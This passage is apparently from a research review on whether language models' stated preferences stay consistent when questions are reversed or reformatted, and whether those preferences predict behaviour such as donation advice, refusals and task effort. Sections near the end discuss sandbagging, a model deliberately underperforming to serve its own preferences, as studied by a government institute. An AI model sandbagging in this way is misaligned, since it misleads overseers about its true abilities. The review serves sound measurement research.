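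A ranking task can reverse the direction of the question while keeping the options and the act of ranking the same. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) gave five models 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with four possible answers. With randomness set to zero, the models ranked the answers once with the most favoured first and once with the least favoured first. The second ranking should be the exact reverse of the first, a requirement the paper calls "reversibility".

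| Model | Same top answer | Same top two, in order | Same full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 61.3% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.4% | 47.8% | 34.1% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 70.7% | 45.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 70.1% | 42.0% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.4% | 37.4% | 28.3% |

The full rankings matched in only 28 to 45 percent of cases, though random rankings of four options would match about 4 percent of the time. Many of the mismatches were small. On a similarity scale where identical rankings score 100 and a ranking with one option out of place scores 75, the mismatched rankings averaged about 70 to 73.

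The questions also have correct answers, and a model that knows the right answer may have no reason to rank one wrong answer above another. If it always put the right answer first but ordered the other three at random, its full rankings would match only 17 percent of the time, even though it had made no mistake. When GPT-4o kept the same top answer, it also kept the order of the other three 52 percent of the time, so its ranking of the wrong answers was somewhat stable.

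Some of the inconsistency would probably have appeared without a reversal. In a separate check, Zhao and colleagues kept the usual direction but replaced the labels A to D with numbers or Roman numerals. The similarity between rankings was then 87 to 93, compared with 78 to 85 after the reversal. For each model, reversing the direction lowered similarity by 6 to 11 points more than relabelling did, which suggests that the reversal had an effect of its own.

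Consistency on one test doesn't guarantee consistency on another. GPT-4o had the most reversible rankings of the five models, but it was also the most sensitive to the order of the answers when Zhao and colleagues asked it to compare two at a time. It chose the same answer after they swapped the order 67 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 83 percent for the other models.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU is an imperfect test of preferences and suggest building a benchmark without right and wrong answers. The five models they tested are also old now. The results are evidence that reversing the direction of a ranking can disturb it, but they don't show how much a current model's values would change.

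Reversing a yes/no question can cause a more severe failure. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes an experiment on when language models decide to use a tool. The standard question was whether using the tool was a wise choice, and three other wordings reversed it. Some models usually answered "No" to both versions. They said "Yes" to the standard question 15 to 20 percent of the time and to the reversed ones 9 to 26 percent of the time, except for one model on one wording, at 43 percent.

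The standard answers alone would suggest that these models rarely preferred to use the tool, while the reversed answers would suggest that they preferred to use it about 75 to 90 percent of the time. A preference for the word "No" is enough to explain this apparent order reversal. Other models remained cautious under both wordings, which is better evidence that their caution was real.

Forced choice between two outcomes avoids this problem because "No" isn't an available answer. With a yes/no question, we can't swap the order of two outcomes and average the results, so reversing the wording is the main way to detect the bias.

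### Losses, gains and extra information

Six models chose a safe option much less often when the description emphasized losses. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested whether this gap would shrink if a model could read more before choosing.

Each scenario came with seven information cards on subjects such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case. A model saw the names of the cards, picked some to read, up to a limit of two, three or four, and then made its choice. The table shows the drop in the share of safe choices under the loss wording, in percentage points.

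| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without them. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with up to four cards.

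The cards may have narrowed the gap between the two wordings by pushing the models toward the safe option. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, and the models usually opened the worst-case card. Under the gain wording, they already chose the safe option 83 to 100 percent of the time without any cards, so that share had little room to rise. A general push toward the safe option would mainly raise the share under the loss wording, which would shrink the gap even if the wording still had the same effect. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that more information makes models less sensitive to wording.

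Percentages hide smaller influences when the content strongly favours one option, as it also does in Rozado's unfavourable scenarios. Chandramouli and Gernand used log-odds in their regressions and still found a significant effect of the loss wording in every model at every card limit, except Qwen3 with two cards. Going from no cards to two also changed the format of the prompt, which may explain part of the drop.

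Imperatrice and colleagues could see such hidden effects because Jev returns probabilities. In the classic gain–loss problem, switching to the loss wording lowered Jev's safe choices only from 100 to 97 percent, but it raised the average probability Jev gave the gamble by 34 points. In an adapted scenario, Jev chose the safe option every time under both wordings, but the loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points. The choices alone would not have shown how large the first effect was or that the second went in the opposite direction.

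The six models in the card experiment answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in which conversational models were sensitive to gain–loss wording but reasoning models were not. The large gaps in the table may therefore not apply to models that reason before answering.

These experiments all asked which option the model would choose. They could easily also ask which option it would reject, using both descriptions. Testing all four combinations of question and description would show whether the two changes affect the model's answers independently. For example, the word "reject" might already draw attention to losses, so the loss wording would have a smaller effect when paired with that question.

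### The utility scale nobody has refitted

The most direct way to test this report's question would be to reuse the outcomes and fitting procedure from *Utility Engineering*, ask the model which outcome it prefers less, and compare the resulting scale with the original. No published study appears to have done this.

The wordings that Mazeika and colleagues quote and the prompts of Ajayi and colleagues are all choose frames. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes new scales for 136 to 168 outcomes per domain, with every sampled pair shown in both orders. It checks that saving more members of a group gets a higher utility than saving fewer, but it doesn't mention a reversed question.

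Some researchers build scales from both positive and negative picks. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) describes models that picked the best and worst of four passages. Each passage's score is the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Picking the worst passage seemed easier than picking the best, which the researchers attribute to their data. Because the score combines both kinds of pick, it can't show whether the two agree. The models were also annotating text, not expressing preferences.

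Anyone who already has the code for a utility study could run the missing experiment with little extra work. They would reverse the question, count the outcome the model doesn't name as the winner, and run the same fit. Choosing the words is harder. Blumer and colleagues grouped their 50 versions of "Which do you prefer?" by the kind of language they used, and versions with decisive or judgmental words tended to produce stronger preferences than versions with aesthetic or psychological ones. Switching from "prefer" to "reject" would therefore change the tone as well as the direction, which is another reason to use "prefer more" and "prefer less".

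Refusals are another possible source of error. A model may say which group of people it would rather save but decline to say which it prefers less. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an unusable answer as half a vote for each option. Suppose a model chooses x 80 percent of the time. A perfectly consistent model would then reject x 20 percent of the time. If the model refuses 20 percent of the time in the reject frame and names x in 20 percent of its remaining answers, counting each refusal as half a vote raises x's share of rejections to 0.8 × 20 + 10 = 26 percent.

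The total is then 106 percent, and the preference looks weaker in the reject frame even though every usable answer is consistent. The researcher should therefore leave refusals out of the main comparison. A model may also refuse mainly on certain pairs, such as those that compare nationalities or religions. Its two scales will then cover different sets of comparisons, so the researcher should compare them only on pairs with enough usable answers in both frames.

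## Whether one utility function fits different question formats

If someone refits the *Utility Engineering* scale with a reversed question and gets a different ranking, they will need to explain why. The three main explanations for inconsistent answers from a language model predict different things about the choose and reject frames.

### Three explanations of inconsistency

The model's answers may reflect a single preference ordering plus noise. In that case, complementarity holds if both frames are equally noisy. If the reject frame is noisier, preferences look weaker in that frame but do not reverse.

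The model may instead have several orderings and draw each answer from one of them at random. Suppose 70 percent of answers come from an ordering that ranks the fall in poverty above the kayak, and 30 percent from one that ranks the kayak higher. The model then picks the fall in poverty 70 percent of the time on the "more" question and 30 percent of the time on the "less" question, so the two shares add up to 100 percent. The same is true for any number of orderings, because each one gives opposite answers to the two questions. A mixture therefore predicts no mismatch unless the question changes how often the model uses each ordering. If the word "less" cut the share of the first ordering from 70 to 40 percent, the model would pick the fall in poverty 60 percent of the time on the "less" question, and those answers would rank the kayak higher.

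Alternatively, each question format may produce its own ranking, and those rankings could differ by any amount.

| Explanation | Answers within one frame | Choose frame against reject frame |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering plus noise | Cycles only by chance | Shares add up to 1, or the strength changes |
| Several orderings, used equally often in both frames | Real cycles possible | Shares add up to 1 |
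| An ordering that changes with the question | May look perfectly orderly | Any mismatch, including order reversals |

Cycles within a frame and conflicts between frames are therefore separate problems. A model's preferences could contain many cycles and still be the same under both questions, or contain no cycles and completely reverse when the question changes.

### Testing for a single noisy ordering

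Suppose a model picks x over y 70 percent of the time and y over z 80 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick x over z at least 80 percent of the time, the larger of the two figures. The idea is that the gap between x and z includes both smaller gaps, so it should be at least as easy to detect as either. A Bradley–Terry scale predicts about 90 percent.

If the model picks x over z only 65 percent of the time, x still wins most comparisons with z, so the ranking x, y, z still holds. This satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the majority choices form a ranking, but it falls 15 percentage points short of strong stochastic transitivity.

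In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young used this property to test whether one noisy ordering could explain the answers of seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four prompts. The test has three steps:

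1. Calculate each item's average win rate against the other 49, known as its Borda count.
2. Fit a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their Borda counts. The curve can have any shape, as long as a larger gap never lowers the predicted win rate.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, and check whether the real answers fall short of strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated ones do.

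The real answers fell short by more in nearly every combination of model and task. This extra shortfall remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each prompt and option order separately, so mixing them didn't explain it. On the sacrifice task, the typical extra shortfall ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was only 0.02 points.

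Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the answers. They also write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That is true only if every item is equally noisy, and the scale in *Utility Engineering* allows the noise to differ between items.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that x is worth 0.5 more than y, and y is worth 1.0 more than z. The model's choices are noisier when x is involved, so the combined noise is 2 in any comparison with x and 1 between y and z. The model then picks x over y 60 percent of the time, y over z 84 percent, and x over z 77 percent. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because it requires the x-over-z rate to be at least 84 percent, even though the model has one ordering and no cycle. Failing this test is therefore evidence against a Bradley–Terry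 scale but not necessarily against the Thurstonian one.

Real cycles would be evidence against both. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If those majorities reflect the model's true rates, no set of values and noise levels could produce them. But this is one of 19,600 possible triples, so it doesn't show how common such cycles are.

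### Several orderings in one model

A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: x > y > z, y > z > x, and z > x > y. Two of the three put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x, so the model favors each of these preferences two-thirds of the time, and together they form a cycle. Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in the eighteenth century.

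Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb conflicting values from the many people who wrote their training text and rated their answers. Their mixture model allows up to five orderings. For each answer it picks an ordering with some fixed probability, and then uses the formula

P(x over y) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(ux − uy))

Here u is an item's value in that ordering, and α is the chance that the model chooses uniformly at random. Otherwise its choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

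They report an effective number of orderings, which gives less credit to orderings that the model rarely uses. Two equally common orderings count as 2. The human answers to the sacrifice task split into orderings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent, which counts as 2.57 instead of 3. These are the figures for the models:

| Model | Sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
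| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

(An asterisk marks a fit that did not settle reliably. Figures near 5 are also doubtful, because in tests on simulated data the method recovered up to four orderings well but struggled with five.)

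In most cases, the mixture also predicted answers to held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the sacrifice and half-life tasks. This is good evidence that the extra orderings capture a real pattern in the answers, because extra parameters that only fit noise would tend to make predictions on new pairs worse.

It is less clear whether they capture competing values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet four models needed two or more orderings to describe their answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion about particular items. The same thing could happen on the sacrifice task, where there is no answer key to detect it with.

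The counts also don't match the violations they are meant to explain. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering on the sacrifice task, but its excess violation there is 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 for GPT-OSS 20B, which has nearly four orderings. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B has one ordering and the largest excess of any model. One ordering of this type can't violate strong stochastic transitivity, so something else must be causing the violations in these cases. It could be unequal noise. Chawla and colleagues mention correlated noise as another possibility, and acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from a true mixture.

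Some of the orderings look like recognizable values. The main human ordering favors saving children and pregnant women, as does Gemma 4 31B's only ordering. The second human ordering favors saving law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. But the human answers came from many people, so the two human orderings may reflect disagreement between them. Gemma 3 12B's orderings are much harder to interpret. For example, one favors saving pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

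The sacrifice task uses a reject frame, with no matching question about whom to save. If the model uses each of its orderings as often for one question as for the other, the list of people to save will be the sacrifice list in reverse, however many orderings there are. But the word "sacrificed" might make a model think about who deserves to die, and "saved" about who most needs help, which could change the weight it gives each ordering. Asking both questions and fitting one set of orderings, with separate weights for each frame, would test this.

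### A test that covers mixtures too

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) also used a reject frame. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. They used six levels of severity and presented the acts in two orders, giving 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated samples.

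In 60 percent of the sets, the majority choices formed a single ranking. Only 13 percent passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow one ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair. Only 22 percent could be explained by any mixture of rankings.

A mixture fits fewer sets than a single ranking because the single-ranking test depends only on majorities, while the mixture test also constrains the percentages. If a mixture ranks x over y 90 percent of the time and y over z 90 percent of the time, both must be true together at least 80 percent of the time, so x must rank above z at least that often. A model that matches those first two percentages but picks x over z only 60 percent of the time passes the majority test and fails the mixture test. The equal mixture of three rankings described earlier passes the mixture test and fails the majority test. Song, Jennings and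 Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, point out that neither property implies the other.

These results are equally strong evidence against the mixtures of Chawla, Thompson and Young and against the usual models of a single noisy ordering, such as Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry scales. Those scales add random noise to each option's utility and rank the totals. This amounts to drawing a ranking at random, so they are also mixtures of rankings. A set of answers that fails the mixture test rules out all of these models.

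The 60 percent figure is high compared with chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided the majority for each pair, the majorities would form a ranking in only about one in 400 sets.

Position bias may explain many of the failures. A model that favoured one position would change many of its answers when the presentation order was reversed. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least bad.

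Position bias can also make a model fail the mixture test when each pair is shown in only one order. Suppose a model's values are 6 for x, 2 for y and 0 for z, and it adds 4 to whichever option comes first. It sees z before x, z before y, and y before x. It then picks x over z and z over y 88 percent of the time each, so a mixture would require it to pick x over y at least 76 percent of the time. It actually does so 50 percent of the time, even though its values are the same in all three comparisons.

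When Wasson and colleagues averaged the answers over both presentation orders and all six severity levels, four of the five models passed both the majority test and the mixture test, with nearly the same ranking. They call this an aggregation artifact, because for three of those models the average ranking matches none of the individual sets, and for the fourth, Gemini, no individual set had passed the mixture test. The warning is fair for averaging over different scenarios, since the resulting ranking may not describe any of them. But averaging over presentation order is the standard way to remove position bias, and they averaged over scenarios and order together. Averaging over order alone, within each severity level, would show how many of the failures came from position.

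The older experiment by Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober suggests this could matter. They combined both orders before testing ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices between gambles, and found only 11 clear violations. But they counted a violation only when the evidence for it was substantial, while a single small departure was enough to fail Wasson's test.

### How much depends on the instrument

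The moral tests all kept the question the same. To find out how much changes with the question, a researcher has to put the same outcomes to the same models in several ways. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, did this for 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, losing its memory between conversations, or human oversight. Eight models answered through five instruments, five times each:

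- **Forced choice:** which of two described states the model prefers, in the wording of *Utility Engineering*.
- **Self-prediction:** which of two states the model expects to choose.
- **Quantitative ramp:** the model tries to collect points, but one option also carries a cost, which the prompt describes in numbers. The score is the level at which the model stops taking the points.
- **Qualitative ramp:** the same task, with the cost described in words.
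- **Exchange rate:** how much of one outcome the model would trade for another.

Hung wanted to know why earlier studies disagree. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences, for example, while a study built on the quantitative ramp found them in only 10.4 percent of the combinations it tested. Those studies used different outcomes, models and instruments, any of which could explain the disagreement.

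The analysis uses generalisability theory, a method for dividing the variation in scores by source. Suppose several teachers mark the same pupils' essays. Some pupils do better than others whoever marks their essays, so part of the variation comes from the pupils. Another part comes from the pairing of pupil and teacher, as when a pupil does well with one teacher and badly with another. In Hung's study the models are the pupils and the instruments are the teachers. Each model gets a profile of scores across the outcomes, and the analysis tests whether the differences between models' profiles stay the same when the instrument changes.

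One utility function mostly doesn't fit different question formats. Excluding random variation between repeats, 87.6 percent of the variance between models' profiles depended on the instrument, and 12.4 percent was common to all five instruments. In simulated data where every instrument measured the same preferences, the share that appeared to depend on the instrument averaged 28 percent and never exceeded 44 percent. In the real data, this share stayed between 78 and 93 percent when any one model or instrument was left out.

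That figure covers only the differences between models. In a similar calculation from the variance components for the ranking that all the models share, about 62 percent of the variance depends on the instrument. The shared ranking is therefore more stable than the differences between models, but still not very stable.

The generalisability coefficient measures how well a profile would carry over to a new set of instruments and repeats, on a scale from 0 to 1. With n instruments and r repeats, it is

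0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/n + 0.3279/(n × r))

The first number is the variance common to all instruments, the second is the variance that depends on the instrument, and the third is random variation between repeats. Five instruments and five repeats give 0.348, compared with 0.051 for one instrument and one repeat.

Hung takes 0.051 as the figure for single-instrument studies, but this is too low for studies that ask each question many times. With unlimited repeats, the last term disappears and the coefficient for one instrument rises to its maximum of 0.12, which is still very low. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

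Instruments with similar formats agreed well. Across the 15 outcomes, forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99 and the two ramps at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the quantitative ramp and −0.29 with the qualitative one. With just 15 outcomes, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.29, positive or negative, about 30 percent of the time. So the two formats may be unrelated rather than opposed. The qualitative ramp might also have a sign error, because Hung had to write the wording for its favourable end.

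The coefficient varied widely by outcome. It was 0.894 for human oversight, meaning that the instruments largely agreed on which models favoured oversight more and which less. It was also above 0.7 for criticism and the properties of a successor model. Four outcomes scored zero: deletion of the model's weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory across conversations. A zero doesn't show that the models have no preference about these outcomes, since five models with identical preferences would also score zero.

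The main analysis covers only five of the eight models because the method needs a score in every cell, and Claude, Llama and Hermes had too many gaps. Claude gave a usable answer 63 percent of the time, and its exchange rate was zero for every outcome that could be scored. The instruments may also measure different things. A model might prefer news of continued human oversight to news of its own shutdown, yet refuse to give up any points for either because its instructions were to collect as many as possible. Disagreement between the two answers would then reflect those instructions.

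None of the instruments reverses the forced-choice question, so the study doesn't test whether "more" and "less" answers agree. The close agreement between forced choice and self-prediction gives some reason to expect that they would, since a reversed question keeps the same options and kind of answer. Adding the reversed question as a sixth instrument would be a simple test. A correlation near 0.99 with ordinary forced choice, after flipping the sign, would put it in the same family.

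Even with the same instrument, the setting can change how strong a model's preferences are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the models' deployment context. According to Hung, the models' exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would lower a rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life to about four, or raise it to about 25.

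### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found more agreement between formats. It tested 35 versions of open-weight models on 5,144 situations, from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over AI policy. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer.

Seventeen versions gave enough usable data to compare ratings with choices. All 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher in all four collections of situations. The median score was 73 percent, where 50 percent would mean no relationship. Ten of the 17 also passed all the study's checks on data coverage and consistency.

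The 73 percent figure probably understates the agreement. The rating scale had only six levels, so many responses may have received equal ratings, and each tie counted as half a success. If a quarter of the pairs were ties, the models would have followed their ratings in about 80 percent of the rest.

The researchers also converted each model's responses into a profile of ten basic values, such as security and achievement. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between profiles from ratings and choices, 0.43 between those from ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between those from choices and free answers. The last two figures are lower partly because another program had to identify the values in the written answers. Chetvergov and colleagues report these correlations as exploratory because that program found no clear values in too many of the answers.

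The 0.73 for ratings and choices is much higher than Hung's 0.01 for forced choice and the quantitative ramp. How much the task changes could explain the difference. A model judges how good a response is both when rating it and when choosing it, whereas in the ramp it decides how much of something unpleasant to accept for points.

The form of the reply can also matter when the question stays the same. In one comparison, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were asked which of two tasks they wanted to do, with tasks ranging from writing a short poem to designing a deadly virus. They replied either in free text or in a fixed format that required them to name a task. Each model preferred the same tasks to doing nothing in both formats, but the strength of the preference sometimes differed a lot. Free text also let the models reason first, and refuse when both tasks were harmful, so the two conditions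 differed in more than the fixed format.

Changing the question can do more than change the strength of a preference. Blumer and colleagues found that some tendencies in choices between names and numbers appear under one way of asking and disappear under another. A preference that disappears completely is hard to explain as the same preference with a little more noise.

### One set of dollar values for two kinds of question

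Correlations show how closely two formats agree, but not whether one utility function could explain both within sampling error. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for flights, apartments and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*.

Researchers gave a model a short description of a customer's preferences and asked it two kinds of question. One asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. The other presented two items with their prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

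Suppose the model's answers are that the customer would pay up to $400 for flight A and $460 for flight B, and the flights cost $350 and $380. The customer then gains $50 from flight A and $80 from flight B. When the model compares the two offers, its answer should be that flight B could cost $30 more and still be as good a deal as flight A.

Ford and colleagues let each item have any dollar value and looked for the values that best fit all the average answers. They then tested whether the remaining error was larger than chance would produce. They ran nine of these tests on each of six models, one for each of three customers in each of three markets. Five models failed all nine tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four.

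The remaining errors were 2 to 6 percent of the typical price for flights and apartments, but for hotel rooms they ranged from 19 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 45 percent for Qwen. Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest error on hotels, so the number of failed tests is a poor guide to the size of the errors.

The two kinds of question gave significantly different values in 42 to 87.5 percent of direct comparisons, depending on the model. But the preferred offer clearly reversed in only 2 to 12.5 percent (one to six of the 48 comparisons). Those are minimum figures, because a reversal counted only when both answers differed significantly from zero. Even so, most of the disagreement was about how much better one offer was rather than which was better.

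That is the same distinction as between a change in preference strength and a reversal of preference order. If reversed forced-choice questions behave similarly, changing the frame will alter the exchange rates between outcomes but mostly preserve their rankings. This is only an analogy, because the models were estimating what a described customer would want, and both kinds of question asked for a dollar amount, not which offer the customer liked less.

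### Separating preferences from mistakes

A mismatch between two formats could also come from mistakes in applying stable preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate both at once. Their model has one set of numbers for what an agent values: its own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. Another set describes how it falls short of acting on those values. The agent may:

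- choose imprecisely, so that it often picks an option that is only slightly worse;
- lapse, and pick at random;
- look only one step ahead, or give too little weight to later results;
- tend to repeat, or avoid, its previous choice.

In one study, three open-weight models played three games about shared resources, and the researchers searched for the combinations of values and mistakes that made the observed choices most likely. In each game, the models played 100 of the 500 scenarios ten times. Repetition helps separate values from mistakes because a fixed preference should produce similar choices each time, while a random lapse should not.

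The researchers also told the models what to value, in 23 different combinations. Fitting both values and mistakes predicted new choices better than fitting only the mistakes, with values fixed to match the instructions, or fitting only the values, with decisions assumed to be nearly perfect. So neither mistakes nor values that differed from the instructions could explain the choices alone.

But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that there is more than one way to divide the model's behaviour between preferences and mistakes. A player who contributes little to a common fund may not care about others, or may fail to see that contributing will pay off later. When the choices fit both explanations, the method's starting assumptions matter. They favour small mistakes, so the method will tend to count an ambiguous choice as a preference. Fitted values also differed between the games and a separate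 set of 15 preference tasks, ten established and five new, although the analysis allowed for mistakes in both.

The approach would be easier to apply to a more/less test, because a forced choice between two outcomes involves no planning. The main mistakes left are lapses, where the model guesses at random, and imprecision. Researchers can tell them apart using pairs with an obvious answer. If a model lapses on 20 percent of reject questions, it will pick wrongly between $10 and $1,000 about 10 percent of the time, and widening the difference won't lower that rate. If it is instead half as precise in the reject frame, a gap of 8 in log-odds shrinks to 4, and it will pick wrongly only about 2 percent of the time. On close pairs, both problems move the choice shares toward one half and look much the same.

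Neither kind of mistake can reverse a majority. If a reversal persists with balanced orders and enough answers, the model could be misreading "less", tending to name the more prominent outcome, or ordering the outcomes differently in the two frames. The controls about Maria's preferences can detect misreading. To test for prominence, a researcher could add a sentence of irrelevant detail to one outcome and see whether the model names that outcome more often in both frames.

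## Whether elicited preferences predict a model's behaviour

Suppose a model's "more" and "less" answers conflict on some pairs, but the scale fitted to its "more" answers still predicts which charities it recommends, which tasks it picks and when it refuses. A researcher who mainly wants to predict the model's behaviour could reasonably keep using that scale and treat the conflict as a fault in the "less" question.

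The opposing argument is that an ordering found only in questionnaires isn't a value, however consistent it is. When a model ranks lives in one country above lives in another, the worry is that it will treat people differently, but a long list of "A" and "B" answers doesn't show that it will.

Both arguments make behaviour the test, and the results so far depend heavily on which behaviour the researchers measured.

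### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether the preferences of five unnamed frontier models affected their behaviour when the models weren't told to act on them. They were interested in sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. A model can't sandbag to serve its own goals unless its preferences affect its behaviour.

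The models expressed preferences among 72 possible donation recipients in two ways. They compared every pair, naming the recipient that "has the most positive impact on the world", and separately ranked 36 of the recipients in a single reply. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. The preferences were then compared with the models' behaviour in new conversations.

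| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give $1,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing a user's $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give advice about a recipient | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when a recipient would benefit | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no significant relationship in two |

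The donation results are weaker evidence than they seem, because asking where to give $1,000 is almost the same as asking the preference question, and the $100,000 prompt included an instruction to give more to "more useful" recipients. A model that simply had opinions about charities would produce the same correlations. The results do show that the model passes those opinions on to users, who may not know it has them.

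The refusals are harder to explain this way. Slama and colleagues repeated each request until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when they ranked one recipient in a pair low, and especially when they ranked both low. But a low-ranked recipient may also be controversial, and training could make a model cautious about controversial subjects regardless of its preferences.

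In the accuracy test, a user asked for help with a true-or-false reading question and promised to donate the prize to a named recipient. The clearest effect was a tiny rise in one model's accuracy, from 88.9 percent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for its most preferred. Another model tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, though that result met the preregistered threshold only on a smaller set of questions.

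On agentic tasks, where a model works through several steps using tools, no model did significantly better for its five favourite recipients than for its five least favourite, but the test could easily have missed a small effect. Each model made 2,650 attempts at one set of tasks, half of them for its favourite recipients. If we treat the attempts as independent and assume a 90 percent success rate, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, twice the effect on the reading questions.

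### Offering preferred outcomes as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* provides a much stronger null result. Its rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, so a separate experiment tested whether the seven models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly.

The models entered writing competitions with four tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. In the prompt, a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other models then judged which entry was better, without seeing the promised outcomes. There were 8,400 comparisons.

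Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays reliably raised the win rate.

This result would mean little if the models couldn't write better entries or the judges couldn't recognise them. The positive control tested this by adding an instruction to make the greatest possible effort, while keeping the promised outcome, a healthcare project at a children's hospital, the same. Entries with that instruction won 76.8 percent of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models therefore weren't already doing their best under the ordinary prompt, yet promising a preferred outcome didn't lead to entries that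 beat it.

The experiment is good evidence that these rankings don't affect how well a model writes, but they could still affect other behaviour. Developers train models to do good work for everyone, which Slama and colleagues suggest may suppress the influence of preferences on performance. Similarly, a human translator who cares about pandas might translate equally well whoever benefits, but still donate to panda conservation.

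The models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred, but they did write worse in one case, when the promised outcome was something harmful that they had probably been trained to oppose. After the researchers removed outright refusals, these entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries written with no outcome at stake.

The main comparison was poorly suited to detecting this asymmetry. In three of the four domains, every outcome was a rescue, so a low-ranked outcome might be saving one person instead of 1,000, which gave a model no reason to hold back effort. If behaviour responds mainly to what a model would reject, utilities fitted to reject-frame answers might predict drops in quality that choose-frame utilities don't. But a general trained aversion to harm could also explain the result without any ranking of outcomes.

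### Choices the model has to carry out

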